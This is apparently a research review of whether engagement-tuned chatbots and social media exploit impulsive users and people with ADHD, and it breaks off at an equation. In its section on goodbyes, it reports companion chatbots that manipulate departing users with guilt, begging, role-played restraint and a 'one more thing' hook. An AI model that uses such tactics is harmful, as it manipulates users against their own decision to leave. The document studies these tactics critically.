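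Even if a larger study confirmed that steep discounting contributes to compulsive use in people with ADHD, it might explain little of that use. Multiplying the correlation between ADHD and discounting (about 0.21) by the correlation between discounting and internet and smartphone use (0.13) gives an indirect effect of about 0.03, less than a tenth of the total that Todorovic and colleagues found for social media. For gaming, a similar calculation with the lower estimate of 0.68 gives about 0.07, or a fifth of the total. These figures are rough, because noise in the tests biases them downward and ignoring the overlap between ADHD and problematic use biases them upward. But the noise would have to be very large for discounting to be the main reason that people with ADHD overuse social media.

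Difficulty stopping looks like a more promising explanation. When the researchers examined hyperactive and impulsive symptoms separately from inattention, self-rated inhibition accounted for nearly all of the link between these symptoms and problematic social media use (0.22 of 0.24), and self-rated timing accounted for a smaller, barely significant part. The researchers had not planned this analysis, which was one of several, any of which could have produced a significant result by chance.

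Another problem with the inhibition questionnaire is that its scores correlated at 0.77 with ADHD symptoms. The two questionnaires may measure much the same thing, in which case inhibition mostly restates the effect of ADHD instead of explaining it. The computer task, which has no questions that could overlap with the ADHD questionnaire, showed no effect. Todorovic and colleagues suggest that future tasks include cues from social media or games, since someone who can easily cancel a key press in a laboratory may find it much harder to ignore a notification.

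### How people with ADHD respond to manipulative design

To learn how people respond to a particular design, researchers have to vary it and observe what people do, because surveys of problematic use cannot show this. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (Mildner, Fidel and colleagues, 2025) tested dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users against their own interests. The researchers built an imitation social network and recruited 135 people, 68 of whom said they had ADHD, to use it on their phones. Each person created an account and then commented on a post. For each task, they were randomly given either a neutral version or one with dark patterns.

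Participants with and without ADHD rated the designs similarly, so the study found no sign that people with ADHD were worse at recognising manipulation. They were also less easily steered towards paying. Compared with a neutral design, highlighting the premium account raised the share of participants who chose it over a free one from 9 to 13 percent among those with ADHD and from 3 to 33 percent among the others.

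The pattern reversed for personal data, where the manipulative version increased disclosure more among participants with ADHD. Before they could comment, participants had to fill in part of a profile with up to nine details, such as a phone number and job title. In the manipulative version, a frowning face turned into a smile as they added more. That version also made two more details compulsory, but for both groups, so this alone cannot explain the difference between them.

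Steep discounting could explain only one of these results. The smile appears immediately and any loss of privacy comes later, so people who discount steeply should disclose more. They should also be more likely to accept a premium account, which brings benefits now and monthly bills later, but participants with ADHD mostly turned it down. Mildner and colleagues suggest instead that people with ADHD may become absorbed in completing a profile, and that their less regular attention may make them miss the cues that push other people towards the premium account. The researchers did not test either idea or measure anyone's discounting.

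Participants also played an invented character and entered that character's details, so they did not risk their own money or privacy. The researchers did not report whether the manipulative design kept participants on the site longer, which is what engagement tuning aims to do.

Some of the manipulation affected almost everyone, which left little room for differences between people. In the manipulative version, 67 of 68 participants ended up with a ticked box that let the site upload their contacts, and the one exception had ADHD. In the neutral version, fewer than half did, again with little difference between the groups.

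## Do chatbots deliver unpredictable rewards and other cues that prolong use?

Surveys of problematic use don't identify which product features hold people's attention. A popular explanation for social media is that its rewards are unpredictable, so people check their phones the way gamblers play slot machines. Critics now say the same of chatbots, and some lawmakers have tried to ban unpredictable rewards in companion chatbots. If the comparison holds, and if people with ADHD are especially susceptible to such rewards, they could respond more strongly to chatbots whether or not they steeply discount delayed rewards.

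### What the animal experiments found

The idea goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who put rats and pigeons in boxes where pressing a lever or pecking a disc could bring food. A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which presses or pecks bring food. In the 1950s Skinner and Charles Ferster compared many such rules, and psychologists still use four basic ones.

| Schedule | When food comes | Typical behaviour |
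|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses | Fast bursts, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies around an average | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | For the first response after a set time | Slow at first, faster as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | For the first response after a time that varies around an average | Steady but slower |

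Variable-ratio schedules produce fast, steady responding for two reasons. Pressing twice as fast brings food twice as often, whereas on an interval schedule it brings hardly any more. And because any press might bring food, there is never an obvious moment to pause. A slot machine uses a version of this schedule in which every play has the same small chance of winning. But Baum (2025) notes in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* that ratio schedules fail to keep animals responding when food comes too seldom.

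When food stops altogether, animals that used to get it for only some of their responses keep trying for longer than animals that got it every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Behavioral and Emotional Responding During Instrumental Learning in Children With ADHD* (2026) describes two explanations. One is that animals fed only some of the time take longer to notice the change. If each response has a one-in-five chance of producing food, ten misses in a row happen by luck about 11 percent of the time, so they are only weak evidence that the food has stopped. An animal that always got food can tell after one or two misses. The other explanation, from the psychologist Abram Amsel, is that animals rewarded only sometimes learn to tolerate the frustration of getting nothing.

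This second finding is about rewards that come only some of the time, whether or not their timing is predictable, and it applies only after the rewards stop. If it holds for apps, people would keep opening one for a while after it stopped being rewarding.

### How surprise drives learning

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. In the simplest model of learning, each error shifts the expectation a little:

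new E = E + α × (R − E)

E is the expected reward, R is the reward received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects a chatbot's answer to be worth 5 on a ten-point scale and gets one worth 9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the error of 4 raises the expectation by 0.8, to 5.8. If the next answer is worth 5, it is now slightly worse than expected, so the expectation falls to 5.64.

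If every answer is worth 9, the expectation rises towards 9 and the surprises fade. If answers vary, the surprises continue, but the good and bad ones cancel out. A chatbot whose answers are worth 1 or 9 at random therefore produces an expectation that hovers around 5, the same as one whose answers are always worth 5. The formula alone does not support the popular explanation that unending surprises make slot machines hard to stop playing.

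Variability would add to a chatbot's appeal if people learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. With learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the user's expectation for the erratic chatbot settles around 7, and the user overrates it. The slot-machine account therefore depends on this kind of bias, or on another reason people would enjoy uncertainty or find it hard to leave.

### Tests on social media

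In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) examined whether likes act as rewards in this sense. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. In their model, posting again soon takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes, and the more likes people have come to expect, the more they stand to miss by waiting. People should therefore post sooner when they have been getting more likes.

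Users waited less time between posts when the expected reward from likes was high than when it was low. The gap was about 18 percent (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8 to 18 percent shorter on the forums. The learning model described about 70 percent of Instagram users better than a model in which likes made no difference.

Because popular people may simply post more, the team also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 participants posted memes to what they believed were other users. Each post randomly received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Participants took 10.9 percent longer to post when they got fewer likes.

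The study did not test unpredictability, though it is often a natural source to cite for the slot-machine comparison. Likes varied over a range of ten in both halves of the session, and only the average changed. A test of variability would keep the average fixed and compare, say, exactly 10 likes every time with anything from 0 to 20. The study also concerned posting, which is a small part of social media use, and the researchers say their data do not show whether heavy use is harmful.

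In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. They fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Frequent posters relied somewhat more on habit, so rewards may matter less for them than whatever triggers the habit.

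Turner and colleagues also tested for the bias towards good surprises. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises performed better in their first sample of 1,138 people, but a model with a single rate performed better in the second, larger sample. They concluded that there was little evidence of a bias, so the most obvious way for variability to inflate a reward has weak support, at least on Twitter.

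### Partial reward and ADHD

Popular accounts often assume that unpredictable rewards hook people with ADHD more than others. A leading theory of reward in ADHD points the other way for learning. Gail Tripp and Jeff Wickens proposed the dopamine transfer deficit account, which *Reinforcement, Dopamine and Rodent Models in Drug Development for ADHD* sets out. It starts from what happens in a typical brain:

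1. An unexpected reward makes dopamine cells fire.
2. Once a cue reliably comes before the reward, the cells fire at the cue instead.
3. This earlier signal strengthens the behaviour even when the reward comes late or not at all.

Tripp and Wickens suggest that the second step is incomplete in ADHD, so the dopamine signal comes only when the reward itself arrives. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* explains that such a late signal strengthens the behaviour less or not at all. This predicts that children with ADHD will learn normally when every correct response brings an immediate reward, learn more slowly when rewards are late or inconsistent, and give up sooner once rewards stop.

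Some brain imaging fits the account. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD*, a review, cites several studies in which people with ADHD had a weaker response to reward cues in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation. A rival theory by Terje Sagvolden and colleagues also predicts that patchy reward will slow learning in ADHD, but it predicts that the behaviour will then persist for longer. Of the two theories, only Sagvolden's would support the worry about slot machines.

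In *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*, De Meyer, Beckers and colleagues (2019) tested these predictions with a game modelled on Skinner's box. Ten coloured balls appeared on a touchscreen, and the child had to find out which colour was correct. A correct press brought a thumbs-up and a sweet, either every time or one time in five on average. After 20 rewards, the game stopped rewarding correct presses for two minutes, without warning the child.

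The reward schedules had large effects. Children needed about 364 presses to earn 20 rewards when one correct press in five was rewarded, compared with 81 when every correct press was. After the rewards stopped, children who had been rewarded one time in five pressed the correct ball about 20 times, compared with 7 times for those who had always been rewarded. But children with and without ADHD did not differ significantly in how fast they learned or how long they persisted.

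Two later experiments used nearly the same game, with four minutes without reward. *Instrumental learning and behavioral persistence in children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity‐disorder* (2023) found differences, but the 2026 experiment, which gave rewards more often, did not.

| Year | Children with and without ADHD | Partial reward | Learning in the ADHD group | Persistence in the ADHD group |
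|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 and 62 | 1 in 5 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2023 | 93 and 73 | 1 in 5 | Slower, even when every correct press paid | Less, after partial reward |
| 2026 | 84 and 83 | 1 in 3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The 2023 result supports part of Tripp and Wickens' account, since children with ADHD stopped choosing the correct ball sooner after intermittent rewards. It contradicts another part, because they learned more slowly even when the reward came every time. Once the rewards stopped, they pressed more balls in total, which looks more like restlessness than attachment to the old reward. In the 2026 experiment, children with ADHD showed more signs of annoyance during play on every reward schedule.

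None of the three experiments found that children with ADHD persisted longer than other children in a behaviour that had been rewarded only some of the time. This is some evidence against a special weakness for unpredictable rewards, but the children played for thumbs-up and sweets for up to half an hour, and adults who have used an app for years may behave differently. The experiments also measured persistence after all rewards had stopped, whereas an app keeps giving them.

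If Tripp and Wickens are right, people with ADHD are most likely to keep using products that reward them immediately and every time, which a good chatbot nearly does.

### Is a chatbot like a slot machine?

*The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (Shen and Yoon, 2025) identifies four features of chatbots that could encourage problematic use: answers vary even when the question stays the same, answers appear immediately and in a visually engaging way, apps send notifications, and chatbots are empathetic and agreeable. The variation in answers is the basis for the slot-machine comparison. The research was not a randomised experiment, so it cannot show how much any of the four features lengthens use.

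A chatbot's answers vary because it usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones. The button for regenerating an answer is the closest equivalent to a slot machine's lever, since one effortless press produces a new answer that may be better or worse. Whether it works as a variable-ratio schedule depends on how often people get what they want. If nine answers in ten are good enough, a user who presses the button after every bad one needs 1.1 attempts on average, which is nearly continuous reward. Someone who wants a role-play character to say something thrilling, and succeeds one time in five, needs five attempts on average, the same ratio as in the ball game. The slot-machine comparison therefore fits some uses of chatbots much better than others.

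Good answers also vary in quality, much as posts vary in how many likes they get. A programmer who usually gets adequate code may occasionally get something brilliant. Unlike a slot machine player, though, a chatbot user can improve the odds by asking a better question. Most practical requests also come to an end, because a user whose spreadsheet formula works has no use for another answer.

Chai Research's tests offer some indirect evidence against the idea that unpredictable rewards keep people using chatbots. Retention rose when the company chose replies that users were likely to accept without asking for a different one. If the uncertainty of asking for another reply had been bringing people back, giving them less reason to ask should have made the chatbot less appealing. The chosen replies may also have been better in other ways, so the tests do not isolate the effect of predictability.

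Later work by the same group puts more weight on reliability. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen et al., 2026) distinguishes escapist role-play, relationships with companions, and "epistemic rabbit holes", which Neuroscience News describes as never-ending cycles of questions and answers. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the research suggests that chatbots are habit-forming because they grant almost any request instantly and with little effort, like a genie. Someone in a rabbit hole gets an answer every time, and each answer raises another question.

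The genie comparison fits steep discounters better than the slot machine does because they want rewards immediately, and getting one every time is even better. Immediate, reliable rewards also make the problem harder to fix. A developer could remove unpredictable rewards without losing much, but people want an assistant to answer promptly and well.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Other designs pressure users when they try to leave. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2026), an American advocacy group, published a taxonomy of manipulative design in chatbots. One example, which 404 Media reports, is the companion app Cute AI, whose exit screen offers the choices "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". According to Neuroscience News, Character.ai warns users who delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared".

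Examples like these show that such designs exist, but not that they are common or effective. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied both questions in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots rather than just closing the app. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

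They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

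Across the first five apps, the average was 37.4 percent. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The chatbots also implied that they would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, and acted as if the user needed permission to leave. A companion app can work without these tactics. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, used none of them.

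The audit cannot show what caused the replies. The companies may have tuned their models for engagement, instructed them to keep users engaged, or let users create clingy characters. Chai is evidence against tuning as the only cause, because its developer had openly trained reward models to keep conversations going, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

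| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. The hook, in which the companion said it had one more thing to say, drew about 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply, partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost none. The hook also added about 82 seconds to the conversation.

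Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies, since people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt made no measurable difference. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75 percent of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they were polite about it. Some offered to come back later.

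A goodbye marks the point at which a user has decided to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, the user then consumes an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items, where p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system. If each further message counts as an item, 0.23 messages correspond to a p of about 0.19, and 3.60 to about 0.78. One sentence from the chatbot would have moved the average participant from the less impulsive user in the earlier example to the more impulsive one. The comparison is rough because the experimenters told participants to say goodbye, and many may not have been ready to leave.

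In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat. It therefore does not depend on a long relationship, although both chats were short compared with months of using a companion chatbot.

The hook, the most effective tactic, was also among the least likely to make people want to quit. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The role-play restraint scored 74 and the begging 70, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hook scored 43, not significantly different from neutral, although people rated it as more manipulative. A company that watched for complaints and cancellations would probably drop the begging and keep the hook. Recognising the trick may still help, because people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out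 of curiosity, according to the HBS AI Institute's summary of the research.

### Unprompted messages and offers of more help

Many general assistants end an answer by offering to do something else, such as turning a plan into a checklist, though they seldom beg users to stay. Like the hook, the offer gives the user a reason to continue at a natural stopping point. It also makes continuing easier, since the user only has to reply "yes". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the offer would act like a preview of the next item.

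However, an offer usually makes clear what the user will get, such as a checklist, while the hook worked by making users curious about something withheld. An offer can also save a user who struggles with planning from having to work out the next step. De Freitas and colleagues did not test offers of this kind, so their figures are weak evidence about ordinary assistants. Offers that hint at something withheld, such as a promise to reveal the one mistake most people make, are most like the hook.

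Unprompted messages affect use before a session begins, by bringing people back. Shen and Yoon include notifications among their four patterns. If a companion writes at unpredictable times, opening the app to look for a message is rewarded on something like a variable-interval schedule, which in animals produces steady responding at a moderate rate. But a notification also signals that a message has arrived, so the user has no need to check, and its main effect may be to interrupt them.

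Theories differ on how notifications would affect people with ADHD. If cues for reward set off a weaker dopamine signal, as Tripp and Wickens suggest, notifications should entice them less than other people. If the difficulty is distraction, notifications should disrupt them more, because they interrupt tasks that are hard to resume. In the phone-tracking study by Sankesara and colleagues, people with ADHD took longer to respond to notifications from social apps. That fits a weaker pull better than a stronger one, but the study was small and did not cover chatbots.

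### Are the effects larger in impulsive users?

De Freitas and colleagues did not compare participants by impulsivity, discounting or ADHD. When they compared conversations, they tested only differences in length. The social media studies also lack these comparisons between participants. Lindström and colleagues knew little about their users, and Turner and colleagues compared theirs by age, gender and wellbeing. It is not safe to guess how people with ADHD would differ, because on Mildner and colleagues' imitation social network, manipulative design influenced them more than others in one task and less in another.

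Asking participants whether they had ADHD would not have been enough, because at a prevalence of 2.5 percent, the 1,161 people in the main goodbye experiment would include about 29 adults with ADHD, or about five for each version of the reply. Researchers would have to specifically recruit people with the diagnosis. Discounting is easier to study, since everyone has a discount rate and the five-choice test is quick.

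Adding that test and a measure of inhibition to the goodbye experiment could also separate two explanations, a preference for immediate rewards and difficulty stopping. People who strongly prefer immediate rewards should stay longer mainly after the hook, which promises something within seconds. People who find it hard to stop should stay longer after every kind of reply, perhaps even the neutral one. If neither group stays longer than other people, the replies are a problem for users in general, and an argument for special harm would have to show that the extra time harms these groups more.

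## What have studies of chatbot use found in these users?

A handful of surveys have measured chatbot use alongside impulsivity, executive function or choices between money now and more money later. Most concern students who use AI for coursework, and they measured everything at one point in time. They can therefore show whether people with certain traits rely on chatbots more, but not whether tuning chatbots for engagement is the reason.

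### Choosing between a chatbot and money

The study closest to the theory of delay discounting is *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues, 2025), in which 420 students in Bogotá who regularly used AI made hypothetical choices between AI tools and money. They first chose between keeping AI for a week and giving it up for that week to receive 10,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.40) immediately. The offer then rose in steps to 100,000 pesos (about $24).

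The crossover point is the amount at which a person stops choosing AI and takes the money. Someone who keeps AI when offered 25,000 pesos but gives it up for 50,000 has a crossover point of 50,000. A higher crossover point means the person values access more. The researchers repeated the questions for two and four weeks without AI, then asked about all three periods again with the money arriving three months later.

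| Time without AI | Average crossover point, money now (pesos) | Average crossover point, money in three months (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3,476 | 2,405 |
| Two weeks | 2,381 | 2,119 |
| Four weeks | 1,667 | 1,595 |

These averages are puzzling because they are all below the lowest amount offered, and they imply that students wanted less money for giving up AI for four weeks than for one. They also imply that students would accept less if the money came later, whereas people who discount delayed rewards should demand more. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues suggest that students value AI mainly for its immediate usefulness, so a long period without it seems less important to them than an immediate restriction.

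The scoring may be a simpler explanation. The published means and standard deviations exactly match a score with only two possible values, 0 and 10,000. The results make sense if 10,000 means that a student took the first offer and 0 means that they did not. About 35 percent would then give up AI for a week for 10,000 pesos now, 24 percent would do so if the money came in three months, and 17 percent would give up AI for four weeks for the same sum now. On this reading, a high score means that AI is worth less to the student, and the scores could not be used to distinguish a student who would give up a week's access for $6 from one who would refuse $24.

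The students also rated 32 statements about dependence on AI, adapted from a social media addiction questionnaire, for a maximum score of 160. The mean was 65.6 in the paper's abstract and 64.34 in its results. Either works out to about 2 out of 5 per statement, which the researchers describe as low. Dependence was almost unrelated to the average crossover point (a correlation of −0.05). A sample of 420 is large enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a strong link is unlikely, but the crude scoring could obscure a modest one.

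Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues did not estimate each student's discount rate, though their questions could have given a rough one. A student who would give up AI for either 25,000 pesos now or 50,000 in three months treats the later sum as worth half as much, which implies a discount rate (k) of about 0.011 per day. Comparing these rates with dependence scores and hours of use would have tested whether students who discount more steeply rely on chatbots more.

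### Impulsivity and coursework

Surveys that ask about impulsivity directly have found a clearer link. Dai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *To cheat or not to cheat?*, surveyed 1,045 Chinese undergraduates and found a correlation of 0.41 between impulsivity and dependence on AI, close to the pooled correlation of 0.37 between impulsivity and internet addiction in earlier research. After the researchers accounted for trust in AI and fear of missing out, students one standard deviation higher in impulsivity still scored, on average, 0.36 standard deviations higher in dependence.

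The impulsivity measure had only two items, which covered preference for immediate answers and impatience with delayed reward. These resemble measures of delay discounting, but they asked about using AI, so they may partly measure how much students like its speed. The team dropped a third item, worded the opposite way, after its scores rose with the other two instead of falling. Dai and colleagues point out that their two items leave out planning and the ability to stop, which looked like the more promising explanation in research on social media.

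Dependence in this survey meant turning to AI by reflex, handing work to it and feeling uncomfortable without it. A student who gets a finished essay from a single message could score high on all of these without having a long conversation.

The survey also offers some evidence of harm. More dependent students were much more likely to pass off AI work as their own (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and impulsivity was indirectly linked to this through dependence (0.23). But any assistant that can write a good essay creates this temptation, whether or not its developer tuned it for engagement. The link between dependence and passing off AI work is also partly due to overlap between the two scales, which both include delegating assigned work.

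Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Mine or Not Mine?*, found a similar link between impulsivity and dependence (0.31) among 239 trainee teachers in eastern China. More dependent trainees worried more that AI-assisted lesson plans were no longer their own work and that their skills were declining. Overall, though, impulsive trainees worried no more than others (a total effect of 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.28).

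The researchers suggest that impulsive people may delegate more and worry less about it, though they call this speculative. If they are right, a company that waits for users to complain will underestimate the problem among its most impulsive users. The two surveys share an author and an impulsivity scale, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite trait, the ability to regulate one's own learning, in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*. They sorted 1,872 students into four groups by academic avoidance, anxiety, sleep problems, distress and control over their AI use. Students who were better at setting goals and managing their time were more likely to be in the low-risk group than in the high-risk one. The measures overlap here too, because the questions on self-regulation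 included whether students tried to solve problems before asking AI. And because anxiety and poor sleep helped define the groups, problems unrelated to chatbots could make a student more likely to be placed in the high-risk group.

### Executive function and ADHD

Executive functions are the mental processes people use to plan, hold information in mind, switch between tasks and stop themselves from acting. They are often weaker in people with ADHD, but many people without the diagnosis struggle with them too. An early study, *Adolescents' use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork* (Klarin, Hoff and colleagues, 2024), surveyed two groups of Swedish students, 385 with an average age of 14 and 359 with an average age of 17. In the younger group, 15 percent used generative AI for schoolwork, compared with 53 percent in the older group.

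The students answered a standard questionnaire on executive function, and those who used AI rated how much it helped them start, plan and complete schoolwork. In both groups, users who had more difficulty with executive function found AI more useful, particularly for completing assignments. Among the younger students, AI use and its perceived usefulness were not significantly related to grades, but only 57 of them used AI.

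This finding could reflect two very different uses. A student who cannot get started may use a chatbot to break an essay into steps before writing it themselves, or may have the chatbot write the whole essay. Either student would call the chatbot useful for completing the assignment. Chatbots were also much weaker then than they are today, so the temptation to delegate everything has probably grown.

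*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), describes the evidence on ADHD and related behavioural problems as sparse. It cites a study by Coyne and colleagues in which American children who used generative AI more had more attention problems, aggression and emotional reactivity. The study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show whether the AI use or the problems came first. The review also cites interviews in which people with ADHD described using AI to start and organise tasks.

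Nagata and colleagues suggest that young people with ADHD symptoms may be especially drawn to a chatbot's constant attention and validation. They offer this as theory, and the studies they cite support it only indirectly. Someone who finds AI useful for schoolwork may have no trouble ending a conversation with it.

### Emotional use and compulsive use

Studies of emotional use point to other vulnerabilities. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes an MIT Media Lab study in which talking to a chatbot by voice seemed to reduce loneliness at first, but the benefit faded. Heavier users were lonelier, relied more on the chatbot emotionally and spent less time with other people. How often people used the chatbot mattered more than what they talked about, especially for those already inclined to form an emotional bond with AI. Lonely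 people may chat more, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is weak evidence that chatting caused harm.

A study that followed Chinese adolescents over a semester found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. According to Vasiliu, using AI to escape bad feelings and find company explained the link, while using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. This is evidence against the idea that dependence worsens mental health, at least over a few months. It provides little evidence about lost sleep or unfinished work, the harms emphasised in the theory of present bias.

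Shen's analysis of compulsive chatbot use, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, drew on 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit boards, according to *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026). Many users described failed attempts to quit, distress when they could not get access, and thoughts dominated by chatbots. While trying to cut down, some dreamed about using a chatbot again.

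The team identified three types: escapist role-play (125 cases), attachment to a companion (86), and epistemic rabbit holes of endless questions (only 13). Rabbit holes most resemble the use of a general assistant, and they most clearly take time from the evening's work. According to Petrova, these users could easily justify the habit to themselves as productive research. That might also make them less likely to post about it as an addiction, so the problem is not necessarily rare.

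People prone to vivid, excessive daydreaming seemed particularly vulnerable to role-play, while lonely people seemed particularly vulnerable to chatbot companions. Writing or drawing helped people who were absorbed in role-play, and those attached to companions did best when they built relationships with other people. Deleting the app had mixed results for all three types. If impulsivity were the main cause, one might expect the same remedies to work more evenly across the types. However, these findings rely on a self-selected group's reports of what helped, and the researchers read only the top three comments under each post.

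### How common is problematic chatbot use?

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires, several adapted from scales for smartphones or social media, and studies report rates using different labels and cutoffs.

| People surveyed | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese adolescents, first survey | AI dependence | 17% |
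| The same study, one semester later | AI dependence | 24% |
| 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe | Addictive patterns of use | 33% |
| 1,872 Chinese university students | High-risk group for AI use and mental health | 15% |

Some of the rise from 17 to 24 percent may reflect who stayed in the study, since the first survey had 5,057 participants and the second had 3,843.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies published by July 2025. Seventeen came from China, 20 used college or university students, and most were one-time surveys. The reviewers sorted the studies into three strands: compulsive use, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Authors often used the same word for different strands, and one study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating.

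Across studies, compulsive use was repeatedly associated with depression, loneliness, social anxiety, escapism, deep absorption, and low self-esteem or confidence in one's abilities. Younger people and men were at greater risk. The review's summary of these correlates does not include impulsivity, perhaps because few researchers had measured it. The evidence for some of the listed links is also mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, which tested a Spanish version of one scale, found no significant link with depression and a small link with anxiety that disappeared after adjusting for students' backgrounds.

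The questionnaires are also harder to interpret for people with ADHD. Nagata and colleagues reproduce an 11-item scale that clinicians could use to assess dependence on AI. One item reads "I have trouble completing work or other responsibilities without generative AI." Someone who had trouble completing work long before chatbots existed, and who now manages with a chatbot's help, would agree with it, and the scale would count that benefit as a symptom. Other items, about feeling restless or distracted without AI, overlap with ADHD symptoms, as some questions about social media do. A higher average score in people with ADHD would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots harm them more. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking how the person managed before using AI, or by comparing days with and without it.

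### Is "AI addiction" a valid category?

Psychiatry's two main diagnostic manuals, the ICD-11 and the DSM-5, do not include AI addiction. The ICD-11 recognises gaming disorder, and the DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, so a behaviour can qualify as an addiction without involving a drug. Researchers disagree about whether chatbot use should be classed with these conditions.

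*Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) argues that ChatGPT's combination of personal answers, emotional validation and immediate rewards could lead people to use it more and neglect other priorities. The paper also suggests that an assistant that keeps adjusting to the task can absorb people so deeply that they lose track of time. It presents no new data and concedes that current fears lack sufficient evidence, but considers the risk real enough to investigate.

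Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on a celebrity he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. He was distressed, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two caring sisters and to avoid romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days. Because he improved after the characters changed, his problem may have had more to do with romantic attachment than with a compulsion to use chatbots.

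Vasiliu cites critics who see concern about AI addiction as a familiar moral panic over new technology. They argue that researchers have not convincingly shown the loss of control, distress and damage to daily life that an addiction requires. Vasiliu also argues that researchers who replace "smartphone" with "AI" in a smartphone addiction questionnaire assume from the start that AI addiction exists, so high scorers will seem to have it. Dagnino and colleagues describe a related dispute over whether problematic AI use is distinct or just another form of problematic technology use.

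The two sides are partly arguing about different people. A student who cannot write without AI relies on a tool but does not necessarily have the control problem of someone who keeps chatting until three in the morning after repeatedly deciding to stop. *GAI hallucinations and user dependence* draws this distinction, noting that a productive person may use AI often without having trouble limiting that use. Vasiliu provisionally describes problematic use as having four features: loss of control, damage to work or relationships, emotional reliance, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. Emotional reliance fits companion users better than people who get absorbed in asking question after question, so even this cautious definition could miss some impulsive users.

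The claim about steep discounters does not depend on settling this dispute. If engagement tuning makes a person lose an hour's sleep three nights a week, it harms them whether or not a psychiatrist would diagnose an addiction. But discarding the addiction label would remove one common argument for special harm, in which researchers find high "addiction" scores in a group and infer that the product has exploited that group.

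### The missing comparison

The surveys measured people's traits but did not vary the chatbot. Chai Research and Meta varied the chatbot but did not report results by impulsivity or discounting. A simple equation for an experiment that does both makes clear what the surveys leave out:

daily minutes = a + b × T + c × z + d × (T × z)

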